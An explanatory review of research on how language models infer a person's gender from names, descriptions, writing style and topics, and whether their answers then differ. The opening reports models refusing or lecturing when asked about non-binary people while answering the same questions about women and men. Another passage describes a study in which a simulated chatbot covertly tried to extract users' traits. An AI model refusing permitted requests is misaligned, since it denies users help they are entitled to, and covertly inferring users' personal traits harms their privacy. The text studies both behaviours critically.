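Sometimes a model's reply rejected the question, for example by stating that physical attributes are unrelated to gender identity or that non-binary people can have any eye shape. The reply then either gave no rating or gave the lowest one, 1, as part of the objection. Wan and colleagues found that these refusals were mostly to questions about non-binary people. Almost all came from Gemini 3 Flash and post-trained versions of publicly available models. The same public models rarely or never responded this way before post-training, which is good evidence that post-training causes the refusals. When Llama 2 called almost every first name neutral, You and colleagues suspected a similar cause.

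Such a refusal is reasonable on its own, since people of any gender can have any eye shape, but the models were much readier to answer about women and men. Wan and colleagues see this as oversensitivity that puts the burden of refusal on an already vulnerable group. Someone who wants help describing a non-binary character or friend might get a lecture instead of the answer another user would get. The protest ratings can also mislead, because anyone who collects only the numbers will read a 1 as a judgement that non-binary people are very unlikely to have the feature, which is nearly the opposite of what the accompanying text means.

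### From a description to a pronoun

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six publicly available models sentences such as "There is a person with a moustache" and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They also varied the surrounding text so that some versions mentioned gender, for instance by asking the model to infer the person's gender, and others did not.

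Prompts that mentioned gender made the models less likely to use "he" and more likely to use "they", even though the physical descriptions were the same. The researchers scored each change from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for completely different ones. Most models averaged about 0.6, which is the score if "he" falls from 80% to 20%, "they" rises from 10% to 70% and "she" stays at 10%. Llama 3.1 8B changed much less. Only 1.5% of the answers that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so "they" rarely just delayed a guess.

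The GAPA question always names a gender, so a model may answer it more cautiously than it would write an ordinary story or caption. Gao and Kreiss report averages over many features, which do not show how much a moustache or long hair changed the pronoun.

Older research on translation shows more directly how descriptive words affect pronouns. Turkish uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a program translating into English usually has to choose one. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) tested four commercial programs on sentences of the form "He/She is [adjective]", using adjectives that were not limited to appearance. Only 6.7% of the translations used a female pronoun, and 83% of those contained an adjective with feminine associations. The programs defaulted to male pronouns so strongly that even a feminine adjective usually did not produce "she". When the researchers added a word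 for "person" to the sentences that had come out as "she", 74% of them changed to "he".

In many languages, the grammar of a sentence like "I am proud of my figure" shows whether the speaker is a woman or a man, so a translation from English has to choose. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) used such sentences to measure stereotypes in translation programs and language models. *EuroGEST* (2025) examined 16 stereotypes in three multilingual models across the official languages of the European Union. It found that "women are beautiful" was among the strongest feminine stereotypes and "men are strong" was among the strongest masculine ones. These results do not isolate the effect of physical appearance, however. For example, the 2023 sentences about beauty include one whose speaker would like to be a fashion consultant, and a model that translates it as a woman's words is responding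 to the speaker's ambitions rather than their looks.

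## How does a model read gender from what a person writes and how?

Most messages to a chatbot contain neither the user's name nor a description of them. A model can still infer gender from style, such as hedges ("maybe", "I think"), pronouns and punctuation, and from topic, such as a hobby or a favourite drink. Linguists studied how both relate to gender long before chatbots existed, and language models learn from text that contains the same patterns.

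### Women's and men's language, on average

In *Language and Woman's Place* (1973), the American linguist Robin Lakoff described a "women's language" that included hedges, tag questions ("It's cold, isn't it?") and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". Lakoff argued that girls learn to talk this way and that people then take women less seriously for it. Lakoff relied mainly on introspection and the speech of acquaintances, so other researchers had to test whether the pattern held.

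Studies of language models still use Lakoff's list. *It's How You Ask* draws on it for four classes of women-associated features and two of men-associated ones, and used GPT-4 to add them to real users' prompts. The 99% accuracy of that study's probe therefore shows how well it could separate two rewritten versions of a prompt, which is easier than telling real women from real men. *StabilityBench* (2026), a test of how much models' answers vary with wording, treats hedges and words like "really" as female-associated and direct commands as male-associated. It doesn't present these features as true expressions of gender, but points out that a simple correlation is enough for a model to learn to link them with gender.

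In 2003 Shlomo Argamon and colleagues found that men's writing contained more "informational" features, such as prepositions and long words, while women's contained more "involved" ones, such as "I", "you" and contractions. Herring and Paolillo looked for the same pattern in blogs in 2006, but it disappeared when they compared blogs of the same type. Women more often wrote diaries, which are full of "I", and men more often wrote blogs that linked to other sites.

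In *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012) describe this history and add a much larger study of 14,464 American Twitter users. They trained a classifier on the 10,000 most common words and symbols, using first names to label each user's gender. It correctly classified 88% of users outside its training data, compared with the 56% that always answering "man" would have achieved. Emoticons, "omg" and most words for relatives were associated with women, while swear words and athletes' names were associated with men.

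The individual cues were weak. Women used 4.28 emoticons and abbreviations per 100 words, and men used 2.99. If the writer is equally likely to be a woman or a man, one such item raises the probability that the writer is a woman only to 59%, which is 4.28 ÷ (4.28 + 2.99). Ten independent cues of that strength would raise it to 97%, because each multiplies the odds by 1.43. Real cues overlap, since someone who writes "omg" probably uses emoticons too, so ten of them justify less confidence. But a classifier with hundreds of words can still be right about most people.

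A model will also misjudge particular kinds of people. Bamman and colleagues sorted the users into groups by vocabulary alone. Most groups were heavily female or heavily male, but none was entirely either, and some reversed the average differences between women and men. Women overall used fewer standard dictionary words than men, yet the group with the highest share of women (90%) used more of them than men did. Several mostly male groups, including ones that talked about technology and marketing, swore less than the average woman. In all, 1,242 men wrote like a mostly female group and 1,052 women wrote like a mostly male one.

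The tenth of women whose language the classifier scored as least female had social circles that were 40% female on average, compared with 77% for the tenth it scored as most female. Bamman and colleagues conclude that people adjust their language to their audience, and that there are many ways to write as a woman or a man. A model may repeatedly misclassify a woman who works mainly with men, because her writing style is a stable habit.

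### Style and topic

Topic and style are hard to separate in ordinary writing, although a researcher can change one and keep the other in an experiment. Bamman and colleagues give the example of "basketball", "bball" and "hoops", which share a topic but differ in style. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025), a study of how models recognise literary style, found that pronouns help to distinguish male from female authors. Even this may partly reflect topic, since a novel with many female characters will often use "she".

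A related task gives some idea of how much topic and style each contribute. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author of each of 34 recent research papers. It did so for 12% of the papers when given five keywords and asked who works on the subject, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text and asked who wrote it. Some of the last increase may come from style, but a full paper also contains more detail about its subject. The experiment tested identification rather than gender inference, and a topic can be a strong cue to gender without identifying anyone.

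The difference between style and topic matters to users who want to hide their gender. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when a language model rewrites a text, the wording reveals less about the author's traits. A message polished by a chatbot may therefore lose some of its stylistic cues, but its topic stays the same, and a model may still infer gender from a topic such as knitting or motorcycles.

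### How well can models identify an author's gender?

Large language models can infer an author's traits without special training. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including sex, age and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got the sex right 97.8% of the time.

That figure overstates the model's accuracy. The researchers labelled the Reddit users' sex from their comments where they could, without asking them, and kept only the labels of which they were at least "quite certain". That left 279 of the 520 users, and the nearly half who were omitted presumably included many whose writing gave little away. Three quarters of all the sex labels, including the few that the researchers later dropped, were in the two easiest of five grades of difficulty. Because the researchers'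 own judgement served as the correct answer, a mistake that GPT-4 shared with them would have counted as a success.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that secretly tried to learn its users' personal traits. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal those traits. The chatbot identified their sex in only 67.9% of conversations, when guessing would give 50%.

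A better test needs real users who have stated their own gender. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a publicly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, to remove messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked the same model to infer each user's gender from the remaining messages.

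The model classified about 76% of users correctly, compared with 66% for always answering "man". It was right for 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only about 57 of the 697 men as women. Overall, it labelled roughly 74% of users as men, although men made up about 66% of the group.

The model also wrote a short explanation for each answer. Zaman and Garimella read 200 of those about gender and found that questions about Linux, software engineering and finance repeatedly led to the answer "male". However, a model's explanation may not match what actually produced its answer. In an example from *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), a model guessing a commenter's gender treated "buddies" and "city boys" as possible signs of a man, added that people often see a canoe club's treasurer as male,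 and then called the overall tone less traditionally masculine. A model could use cues like these to write a plausible case for either answer.

For half of the users whose gender the model settled on correctly, the first 5% of their history was enough. It needed more of the history for women (37% on average) than for men (21%). Stereotypes may not explain all of these inferences. Grammar may also have helped with the Brazilian users, because Portuguese adjectives often mark the writer's gender.

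The study recorded gender only as male or female. Knupleš, Falenska and Miletić (2024) note that most earlier research had the same limitation. They collected YouTube transcripts from transgender, cisgender and non-binary speakers so that researchers could test models on a wider range of people.

### From a guess to a tailored answer

The researchers in these studies asked the model to guess, but a chatbot can also guess without being asked and tailor its answer to that guess, which is called implicit personalization. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling of "color" suggests an American user, so the best answer is "brown". A user who writes "colour" probably means the black and white ball used in soccer.

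They define implicit personalization in terms of cause and effect. Let B be the background that the model infers and Y its answer. For gender, implicit personalization occurs if

P(Y | do(B = woman)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = man))

Here P(Y) is the probabilities of all the possible answers, and "do" means a researcher sets the inference to a chosen value without changing the question's meaning. If the probabilities change, the inference affects the answer.

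Directly controlling what a model infers about a user's gender is difficult, so Jin and colleagues change the text instead. They rewrite a question in the style of a different group, keep its meaning, and compare the answers over many such pairs. This is a counterfactual test with style as the cue. However, wording can affect an answer even if the model infers nothing about the user, a problem that swapping names largely avoids. For example, a model might answer a blunt question bluntly without inferring anything about gender.

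Jin and colleagues think implicit personalization can be good or bad, depending on the case. The football answer helps the user, but giving students a worse answer because their writing suggests a poorer background harms them. To judge a case, the researchers suggest asking whether users benefit, whether the practice breaks any law, and whether users know about it and agree to it.

### Probes and surprisal

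Researchers can apply a probe to a model's activations to find out whether it has inferred a gender that its answer doesn't mention. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if a model had only two activations, 1.5 and 1, and a probe for "woman" had weights of 2 and −1, the score would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2. A standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), turns this into a probability of 88%. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, or stage of processing. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on messages where the user's gender is known, and then apply it to messages where it isn't.

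Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to the model. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, so a probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit and one quarter gives 2 bits. A researcher can add an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and compare the surprisal of "female", "male" and "non-binary". Of these, the word with the lowest surprisal is the one the model is most likely to write. This method needs no training, but if researchers record only which word had the lowest surprisal, a small difference counts as much as a large one.

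In 2024 Chen and colleagues applied probes to a chat version of Llama 2 and found that it contained a rough representation of its user, including age, gender, education and social class. They built a dashboard to show users this representation. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández argue in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) that the probes could not separate a user's gender from stereotyped subjects, because a language model wrote the probes' training conversations and conveyed the users' traits mostly through stereotypes.

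In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on explicit statements such as "I'm a woman". Each message also mentioned someone else with different traits, so the probe had to learn which traits belonged to the user. They then applied the probes to users who had mentioned only a job or a preference. In three of the four models, the more women there are in an occupation in the United States, the more female the probe rated the user, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87.

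The same held for tastes. An earlier survey had asked 398 Americans how feminine or masculine they considered various foods, sports, vehicles and other items. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the probe put pairs of foods in the same order as people did 92% of the time, and pairs of sports 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The fourth model, OLMo 2, has public training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check where the associations might come from. The share of women among people described in that data as doing a given job or sport correlated at almost 0.8 with how female users with that job or sport appeared to the model. This is consistent with the model having learned the associations from its training data, but doesn't prove that it did.

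### When topics contradict what the user has said

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether stereotyped topics alone could change what a model inferred about its user, and whether they could still do so after the user had stated their gender. They wrote 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three publicly available models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The conversations covered age, race and social class as well as gender.

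In each conversation, a simulated user opens with a greeting, which sometimes states the user's gender ("Hi, I'm a woman"), and then sends six messages about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. A typical message is "I am really into {hobby}. Do you have any recommendations?" The researchers filled the gaps with 404 stereotyped items, such as beer for men and clothing design for women, or with neutral ones, such as bread and watching movies. Most of the stereotyped items came from 141 social science articles. The researchers found no suitable items for non-binary people.

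They measured the result in four ways. Two of these, probes and surprisal, were used to examine how the model internally represented the user's gender. They also asked the model directly, "What is my gender?", and indirectly, by requesting something that depends on gender, such as a social media profile with the user's pronouns. They did not add any of these questions to the conversation.

When asked directly, none of the three models ever named the stereotyped gender for users who had not stated theirs. The models named the stereotyped group for age, race and social class in no more than about 2% of direct answers. The other measures gave a different result. The table shows how often each one pointed to the stereotyped gender at the end of the conversation, after neutral topics and after stereotyped ones, as percentages rounded to whole numbers.

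| Model | Stereotyped topics | Probe | Surprisal | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Women's | 36 → 93 | 76 → 99 | 20 → 40 |
| Gemma | Men's | 61 → 72 | 25 → 62 | 20 → 35 |
| Llama | Women's | 0 → 20 | 100 → 100 | 18 → 21 |
| Llama | Men's | 0 → 11 | 0 → 17 | 8 → 8 |
| OLMo | Women's | 0 → 0 | 16 → 74 | 9 → 15 |
| OLMo | Men's | 2 → 11 | 85 → 95 | 21 → 27 |

Topics clearly affected all three models, but the measures often disagreed. After women's topics, OLMo's probe never indicated that the user was a woman, while surprisal did in 74% of conversations. Gemma's probe assigned a gender to about 96% of users who had discussed only neutral topics. The models' defaults also differed. After neutral topics, surprisal always favoured "female" in Llama and usually favoured "male" in OLMo.

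The most likely reason for the odd probe results is that the probes were trained only on greetings and then applied to much longer conversations. Even when users had stated their gender and then talked about neutral topics, OLMo's probe was right about only 44% of them by the end, although surprisal still favoured the correct gender in 90% of cases. The probe's zeros are therefore poor evidence that OLMo inferred nothing.

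Some of the items also reflect what women and men tend to like, according to the articles they came from. If more men than women drink beer, a preference for beer is weak evidence that a user is a man, and a small shift would be reasonable. The shift is no longer justified once a user has said "I'm a woman", because her taste in drinks then adds no information about her gender.

The models' internal representation of the user's gender still shifted with the topic. When users said they were women and then raised men's topics, Llama's probe classified them as men in 38.6% of conversations, compared with 0.4% after neutral topics. When men raised women's topics, it classified them as women in 28.6%. Gemma's probe misclassified men more often than women (41.4% against 29.4%). It did worst with non-binary users, classifying them as the gender stereotypically associated with the topic in 56% to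 60% of conversations, more often than as non-binary. Llama's probe classified non-binary users correctly much more often, in 89% of conversations with women's topics and 77% with men's.

These were small models from 2024, and most users would send fewer than six stereotyped messages in a row. Neplenbroek and colleagues also note that the stereotypes they used are largely American. The percentages show that a topic can outweigh a plain statement inside a model, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens to real users.

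### What a probe does not prove about behaviour

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a person's gender, but the model may not use that information. In the same Llama conversations, when women had raised men's topics and then asked Llama what their gender was, it correctly said they were women 97.6% of the time, even though the probe had classified 38.6% of them as men. Its answers to indirect questions mentioned only men in 6.1% of cases, up from 3.2% after neutral topics. The probe's 38.6% is therefore much higher than the rate at which Llama misgendered these women.

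The shift was more visible in Gemma's answers. When non-binary users had discussed women's topics, 26.3% of its indirect answers mentioned only women, compared with 13.5% after neutral topics. So a model's internal representation of a user's gender can affect its answers, but the effect varies between models and questions.

It is also hard to be sure what a probe has detected. "Ballet" and "woman" often occur together in training text, so a model may represent them in similar ways. A probe trained on "I'm a woman" could then respond to a mention of ballet even if the model has not connected it with the user's gender. A probe is also limited to the categories its designers gave it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) presents a more open-ended method, which trains a second system to describe a model's activations in words, though those descriptions need checking too.

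Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered models along the direction that their gender probe had found, the models' guesses at the user's first name moved from men's names to women's. This shows that the direction affects how the models guess names. Finding out whether it also affects their help with a cover letter would require examining their answers to such requests.

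## Does a chatbot answer differently when it takes the user for a woman or a man?

Chatbots sometimes answer women and men differently, but the measured differences are mostly small and depend on which cues the model has. OpenAI's staff changed only the user's name and found no significant effect on the quality of the answers. When researchers at Johns Hopkins University reworded requests in language associated with women, the replies became slightly plainer. A team at Oxford found that two models answered the same factual questions a little differently after conversations with women than after conversations with men. The study of names comes closest to isolating gender, because wording and conversations differ in many ways besides the user's gender.

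### Changing only the user's name

Eloundou and colleagues replayed real requests to ChatGPT under different user names, some more common among women and some among men. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the research, lists six language models and 66 tasks in nine domains. The researchers compared two genders and four races and ethnicities.

The chats were private, and there were too many answers for people to read. So the researchers had a second model, GPT-4o, compare pairs of answers and judge whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype.

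A pair of answers can look stereotyped by chance, but chance reverses a stereotype just as often. The researchers therefore calculated a net rate:

net rate = P(stereotype | answers as given) − P(stereotype | answers swapped)

The first term is the share of pairs that the judging model labels as showing a harmful stereotype. The second is the share it would label that way if the woman had received the man's answer and the man the woman's. If the model labels 30 pairs in 1,000 as stereotyped as given and 29 after the swap, the net rate is 3.0% minus 2.9%, or 0.1%.

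A net rate near zero can mean either that names make no difference or that the model follows stereotypes in some answers and reverses them in others, so that the two cancel out.

In one example of the differences the researchers were looking for, ChatGPT answered a request for "ECE" projects by giving Ashley projects for early childhood education and Anthony projects for electrical and computer engineering. A woman studying engineering or a man training to teach small children would have to notice the misunderstanding and ask again.

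The researchers found no significant difference in quality between answers to users with women's names and answers to users with men's names. The net rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1% of answer pairs overall. It was higher when users asked for stories, where the model has to invent the characters and plot. Many other requests, such as fixing a line of code, leave little room for stereotypes and lower the average. The overall figure therefore understates the rate for people who mainly use a chatbot to write fiction.

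Name biases were three to twelve times smaller after reinforcement learning, and the "44:4" example suggests one reason is that the model stopped guessing what a very short question was about. Part of the improvement may come from models getting better at interpreting requests rather than from learning anything about gender. Comparing models before and after training can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning always reduces bias, because the result depends on which answers the raters reward.

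The study mainly covered English, text-only chats and common American names, which it sorted into two genders. Its models date from 2024 or earlier.

### The name test on newer models

OpenAI has since included a version of this test in its system cards, the documents where it reports a new model's safety tests. In the test described in the 2026 card for GPT-5.5, the user gives a name, such as Ashley or Brian, the model greets the user by name, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o again rates the answers for harmful differences, and OpenAI reports that GPT-4o's ratings are consistent with people's. The test uses more than 600 requests, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini had often given biased answers to them.

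GPT-5.1 scored 0.0128, GPT-5.2 scored 0.00997, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0088 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112 (lower is better). OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on a par with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.5's score was also within the margin of error of those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. There is no clear trend across the four models.

These scores are not comparable with the 0.1% in the original study, because OpenAI doesn't state their unit and chose harder requests. It also divides the raw result by ten to estimate bias in normal use, because it considers the requests about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones. That factor may not be right for every model. A newer model could answer the requests that caused trouble for GPT-4o mini without bias and still give biased answers to requests the test leaves out. The card for GPT-5.6 describes the same selection of requests, and OpenAI still used GPT-4o as the judge, so any gaps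 in the test probably remain.

### Changing only the wording

OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the original study that many users never share a name and that other information probably affects the answers too. That information may include how people phrase their requests. In *It's How You Ask*, Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field tested this with workplace writing, where a worse draft might lose someone a job or a colleague's respect.

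They took 427 requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications or cover letters, and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 then rewrote each request twice, once in women-associated language, which here included "we" and "our", and once in men-associated language. One request began "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review" in the men-associated version and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal" in the women-associated version.

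GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model answered both versions. The researchers compared the replies on length, average word length, variety of vocabulary and two standard readability formulas. The table shows where they found differences. "Plainer" means the replies to women-associated requests had shorter words on average and were easier to read.

| Type of writing | GPT-4 | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
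|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Plainer and shorter | Plainer | Plainer | Plainer |
| Job applications | Plainer | Plainer | Plainer | One measure differed |
| Resignation letters | One measure differed | No difference | Plainer | No difference |

The effect on emails is the most convincing, because all four models showed it. The weak results for resignation letters may only reflect how few there were. Replies to women-associated requests were shorter only in GPT-4's emails, though the paper's abstract describes them as shorter in general.

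GPT-4 also replied less formally to women-associated requests. The formality score rises with the share of nouns and similar words and falls with the share of verbs and similar words. Emails scored 60.2 for women-associated requests and 63.1 for men-associated ones, and job applications scored 66.0 and 67.7, respectively. For resignation letters, the paper gives two conflicting results, one statistically significant and one not. The researchers found no difference in politeness or in how confident and authoritative the replies sounded.

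### Wording compared with names

Van Koevering and Field then tested whether a name mattered more than the wording. They ended each request with "Sign off as [name]", using the ten most common women's and ten most common men's names in the 1990 US census. The table shows the averages for GPT-4. The school grade is the level of American schooling a reader would need, according to one of the readability formulas.

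| Replies | Women-associated wording, woman's name | Women-associated wording, man's name | Men-associated wording, woman's name | Men-associated wording, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, number of words | 193 | 210 | 212 | 212 |
| Emails, school grade | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Job applications, number of words | 281 | 287 | 285 | 283 |
| Job applications, school grade | 13.4 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

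The name had no significant effect on any of these measures. The wording affected the school grade but not the length. GPT-4 wrote shorter emails in the main experiment, but the difference in length was not significant here.

The table shows a gap of roughly a third of a school grade for emails and a little under half a grade for job applications, though the paper calls the effects of wording large. Few people would notice such a gap between two cover letters, but it could matter across millions of letters if employers prefer the more complex ones.

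It is uncertain whether plainer replies make their author seem less competent, since plain writing is often better writing. Van Koevering and Field first tested this by showing GPT-4 105 pairs of its own replies, 78 of them job applications and the rest resignation letters, and asking which author seemed more competent. GPT-4 chose the reply to the men-associated request 25 times and the reply to the women-associated request 11 times, and it called the other 67 valid comparisons a tie. The results were similar for which author seemed smarter, and closer to even for seniority and power. The researchers treat these results as preliminary, and a better test would ask recruiters.

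The sign-off test is also limited because a name at the foot of a letter may belong to the user or to someone the user is helping. And measures of length and readability would not detect a difference if a model wrote equally complex letters for Ashley and Brian but praised different qualities in them.

### How realistic the reworded requests were

GPT-4, rather than women and men, wrote the two versions of each request, and it sometimes changed more than the style. In one original request, a student wanted help writing to a professor about a homework grade. In the women-associated version, the student asked for guidance on how to write the email, while in the men-associated version the student only said they needed to send one. A model could reasonably answer these differently. Three people compared 60 rewritten requests with the originals, and for 57 of them, at least two of the three thought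 the rewrite was still a request for the same thing.

Raters also scored how much the requests sounded like something a real user would write, on a scale from 1 to 5. Real requests averaged 4.37, men-associated rewrites 4.33, and women-associated rewrites 3.35. Some of the effect may therefore come from the women-associated rewrites sounding less natural.

The rewriting also made these features much more frequent than they are in real requests. The researchers found hedges in about 5% of real WildChat requests and tag questions in fewer than 1%. They counted an average of nine hedges per women-associated email request, compared with about three per men-associated one. The effect would probably be smaller, if there is any, for someone who writes "maybe" once.

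The experiment also does not show how current chatbots respond to women-associated language. It tested GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and three small or mid-sized models from 2023 and 2024.

### Could the models be echoing the user?

A model can match the tone of a request without inferring anything about gender, so the researchers checked GPT-4's replies for tone matching.

Van Koevering and Field first measured how well a feature of the request predicted the same feature of the reply, such as whether readable requests got readable replies. The links were weak. The strongest was for the number of different words in job applications, where the request accounted for 34% of the variation between replies. For formality in emails, it accounted for 8%. They conclude that simple echoing of the request cannot explain the differences.

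This conclusion is too strong. Replies vary for many reasons, above all because users want different things, and that keeps the percentages low even if the model does echo the user. The two kinds of request differed by about 15 points in formality, and the emails that GPT-4 wrote in reply differed by about 3. If each extra point of formality in a request added 0.2 points to the reply, echoing would account for the whole gap:

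15 × 0.2 = 3

A more direct test would compare women-associated and men-associated requests that are equally formal.

The second check was whether features of the request carried over to the reply. GPT-4 used more hedges when the request had more of them. Its emails averaged 1.5 hedges for women-associated requests and 1.0 for men-associated ones. Its job applications also contained more words such as "we" and "our". The researchers estimated that this carry-over explained part of the difference in complexity on a few measures but left much of it unexplained.

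Politeness is the best evidence that GPT-4 does not copy everything in a user's request. The women-associated requests were between 7 and 60 times as polite, depending on the type of document, yet the replies were about equally polite. GPT-4 seems to have made a resignation letter as polite as such a letter should be, regardless of how polite the request was.

Another possible cause is the text around the draft. In the paper's example, the reply to "Let's compose an email together" began with an offer of help and a few chatty sentences, while the reply to the direct request went straight to the subject line. If the researchers measured whole replies, as their description suggests, those opening sentences would make the first reply look less formal even if the two emails were equally formal.

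### Does the model connect the wording with gender?

The study's abstract suggests that names and wording share an underlying mechanism, which would mean that models treat hedged wording much as they treat a woman's name. The evidence is that probes of a small Llama model were most accurate at the fifth of its 28 layers, both for the wording (98.8%) and for the gender of the sign-off name (71.7%).

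Two kinds of information can peak in the same layer and still be unrelated. The researchers found that the wording was almost as easy to read from the model whichever name followed it, and they conclude that the model stores the wording and the name largely separately. That counts against the idea that the model converts both into one judgement about the user's gender.

They also tried activation patching, which means copying a model's activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. They copied the activations for a men-associated request into a run on the women-associated version, one layer at a time. The model's next-word predictions changed most when they patched the early layers, and most of all at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. The probes could not detect the wording at that layer, so the patching seems to have measured the general effect of swapping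 one request for another, not the effect of what the probes had found.

This study is good evidence that GPT-4 and some smaller models responded differently to these rewritten requests, but weak evidence that they did so because they took the user for a woman. The distinction matters less to users than to researchers. According to the paper, anyone who writes this way could get the plainer reply, including a man who hedges. If more women than men write this way, women will get the plainer reply more often, whether or not the model has inferred their gender.

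### Asking the same question after different conversations

Real conversations avoid the problem of artificial wording. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people talked to 21 language models and stated their gender, age, ethnicity and other details. The conversations were short, averaging 3.4 turns. The dataset's creators let some participants talk about anything and asked others to discuss their values or something controversial.

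The researchers added a new question to the end of each conversation, as if the same user had asked it, and gave the whole text to two publicly available models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They used the same questions, in identical words, for every user, so any difference between the answers to women and men had to come from something in the earlier conversation.

The questions covered five subjects: whether a symptom needs medical attention, what legal rights the user has, whether the user qualifies for a US government benefit, politically charged facts such as the causes of climate change, and what starting salary to ask for. The researchers designed the questions so that the right answer would not depend on who was asking, and a doctor checked the medical ones. Each question called for "yes", "no" or a number. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers recorded the probability that the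 model gave to "yes".

For each question, they tested whether that probability differed between groups of users, adjusting for age, ethnicity and type of conversation. In some subjects, more than half of the questions showed a statistically significant difference between women and men. Between non-binary users and men, around 10 to 20% did, even though few non-binary people took part.

### How much the answers changed

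The models may have flipped few answers from "yes" to "no", although the paper describes these results as models changing their answers. A question counts if the probability of "yes" shifts by a statistically significant amount, and with so many conversations a tiny shift can be significant. Suppose half of the 1,396 participants were women and half were men, and the probability of "yes" typically varied by 10 percentage points from one person to another. A gap of about one point between women and men would then be statistically significant.

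The share of affected questions also depends on which questions the researchers chose. For medicine and law, they kept those that left each model most uncertain. Uncertain answers are easier to change, so the shares are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions. About one question in twenty would also count as affected by chance, but that is far too few to explain a result above half.

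A difference on a single question may favour either group, so the researchers also looked for consistent differences across each subject. These did not all run in the same direction:

- Llama 3 recommended slightly higher starting salaries to women than to men with the same qualifications. Qwen3 did the same for non-binary people. The largest average gap between any groups in the study, including ethnic groups, was just over $400, and the gender gaps were smaller.
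- Llama 3 was more likely to give women and non-binary people the legal answer that favoured them, such as that they could refuse to let an employer track their phone.
- Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for government benefits than to tell men so.
- Qwen3 was less likely to advise non-binary people than men to seek medical attention.
- Both models gave women and non-binary people more politically liberal answers to factual questions.

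Men therefore did slightly worse on salaries and legal rights in one model, and women did worse on benefits in both. The benefits result is the most troubling for women, because a woman who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify may never apply.

The effect is also small on average. The paper gives the effects in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of a "yes", and plots those for benefits on a scale that runs to about −0.05. An effect of that size would lower a 50% chance of "yes" to 48.8%. The scales for the other yes-or-no subjects run to roughly 0.1, which would raise a 50% chance to 52.5%. Effects on individual questions may be larger than these averages.

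The researchers also did not score whether the answers were correct. A lower rate of "yes" to women on benefits questions could mean that the models wrongly told more eligible women that they did not qualify, or that they wrongly told fewer ineligible women that they did. On climate change, the researchers classed it as liberal to answer that human activity is the cause, which is also the accurate answer. A shift towards liberal answers for women on that question would mean that women got better information than men.

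### What else differs between women's and men's conversations

The paper's title attributes the differences to the way people talk, but the experiment did not isolate that factor. The researchers acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright. If a user writes "as a woman" and the model adjusts its answer, it has not inferred her gender. The paper doesn't report how many users stated their identity, so we can't tell how much of the effect would remain without them.

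Conversation topics are another possible cause. The researchers adjusted for whether participants could choose their subject, but not for the subject itself. If more women than men had argued for action on climate change, a model might lean towards a liberal answer to the next question because of what the user had just said. A man who had made the same argument would presumably get the same answer.

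The earlier conversations also included a chatbot's replies. If that chatbot had treated women and men differently, the difference would carry over into the new test. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for which of the 21 models had taken part, but that does not remove differences in how a single model treated women and men.

These problems come from using real conversations, in which people mention their gender, choose their own topics and build on earlier replies. A deployed chatbot would have all of that information too. The study is therefore better evidence that women and men may get different answers than it is of the reasons for the difference.

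The test may also overstate or understate how often this happens in practice. Real users rarely jump from a debate about values to a question about benefits, and the sudden change of subject could make the earlier conversation affect the answer more or less than usual. Real users would also word the final question themselves, which would give the chatbot another sign of their gender. The test removed that cue by using the same wording for everyone.

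## When does a wrong or stereotyped inference misrepresent people?

A language model can get a person's gender wrong, leave a group out of its stories, or describe women and men by stereotype. Researchers usually call all three representational harms. Measures of an answer's quality mostly don't detect them, since a well-written letter can still call a man "she". The leading models now do well when a text states someone's pronouns but are less reliable when it doesn't, and people disagree about which of the resulting errors do harm.

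### Tests with declared pronouns

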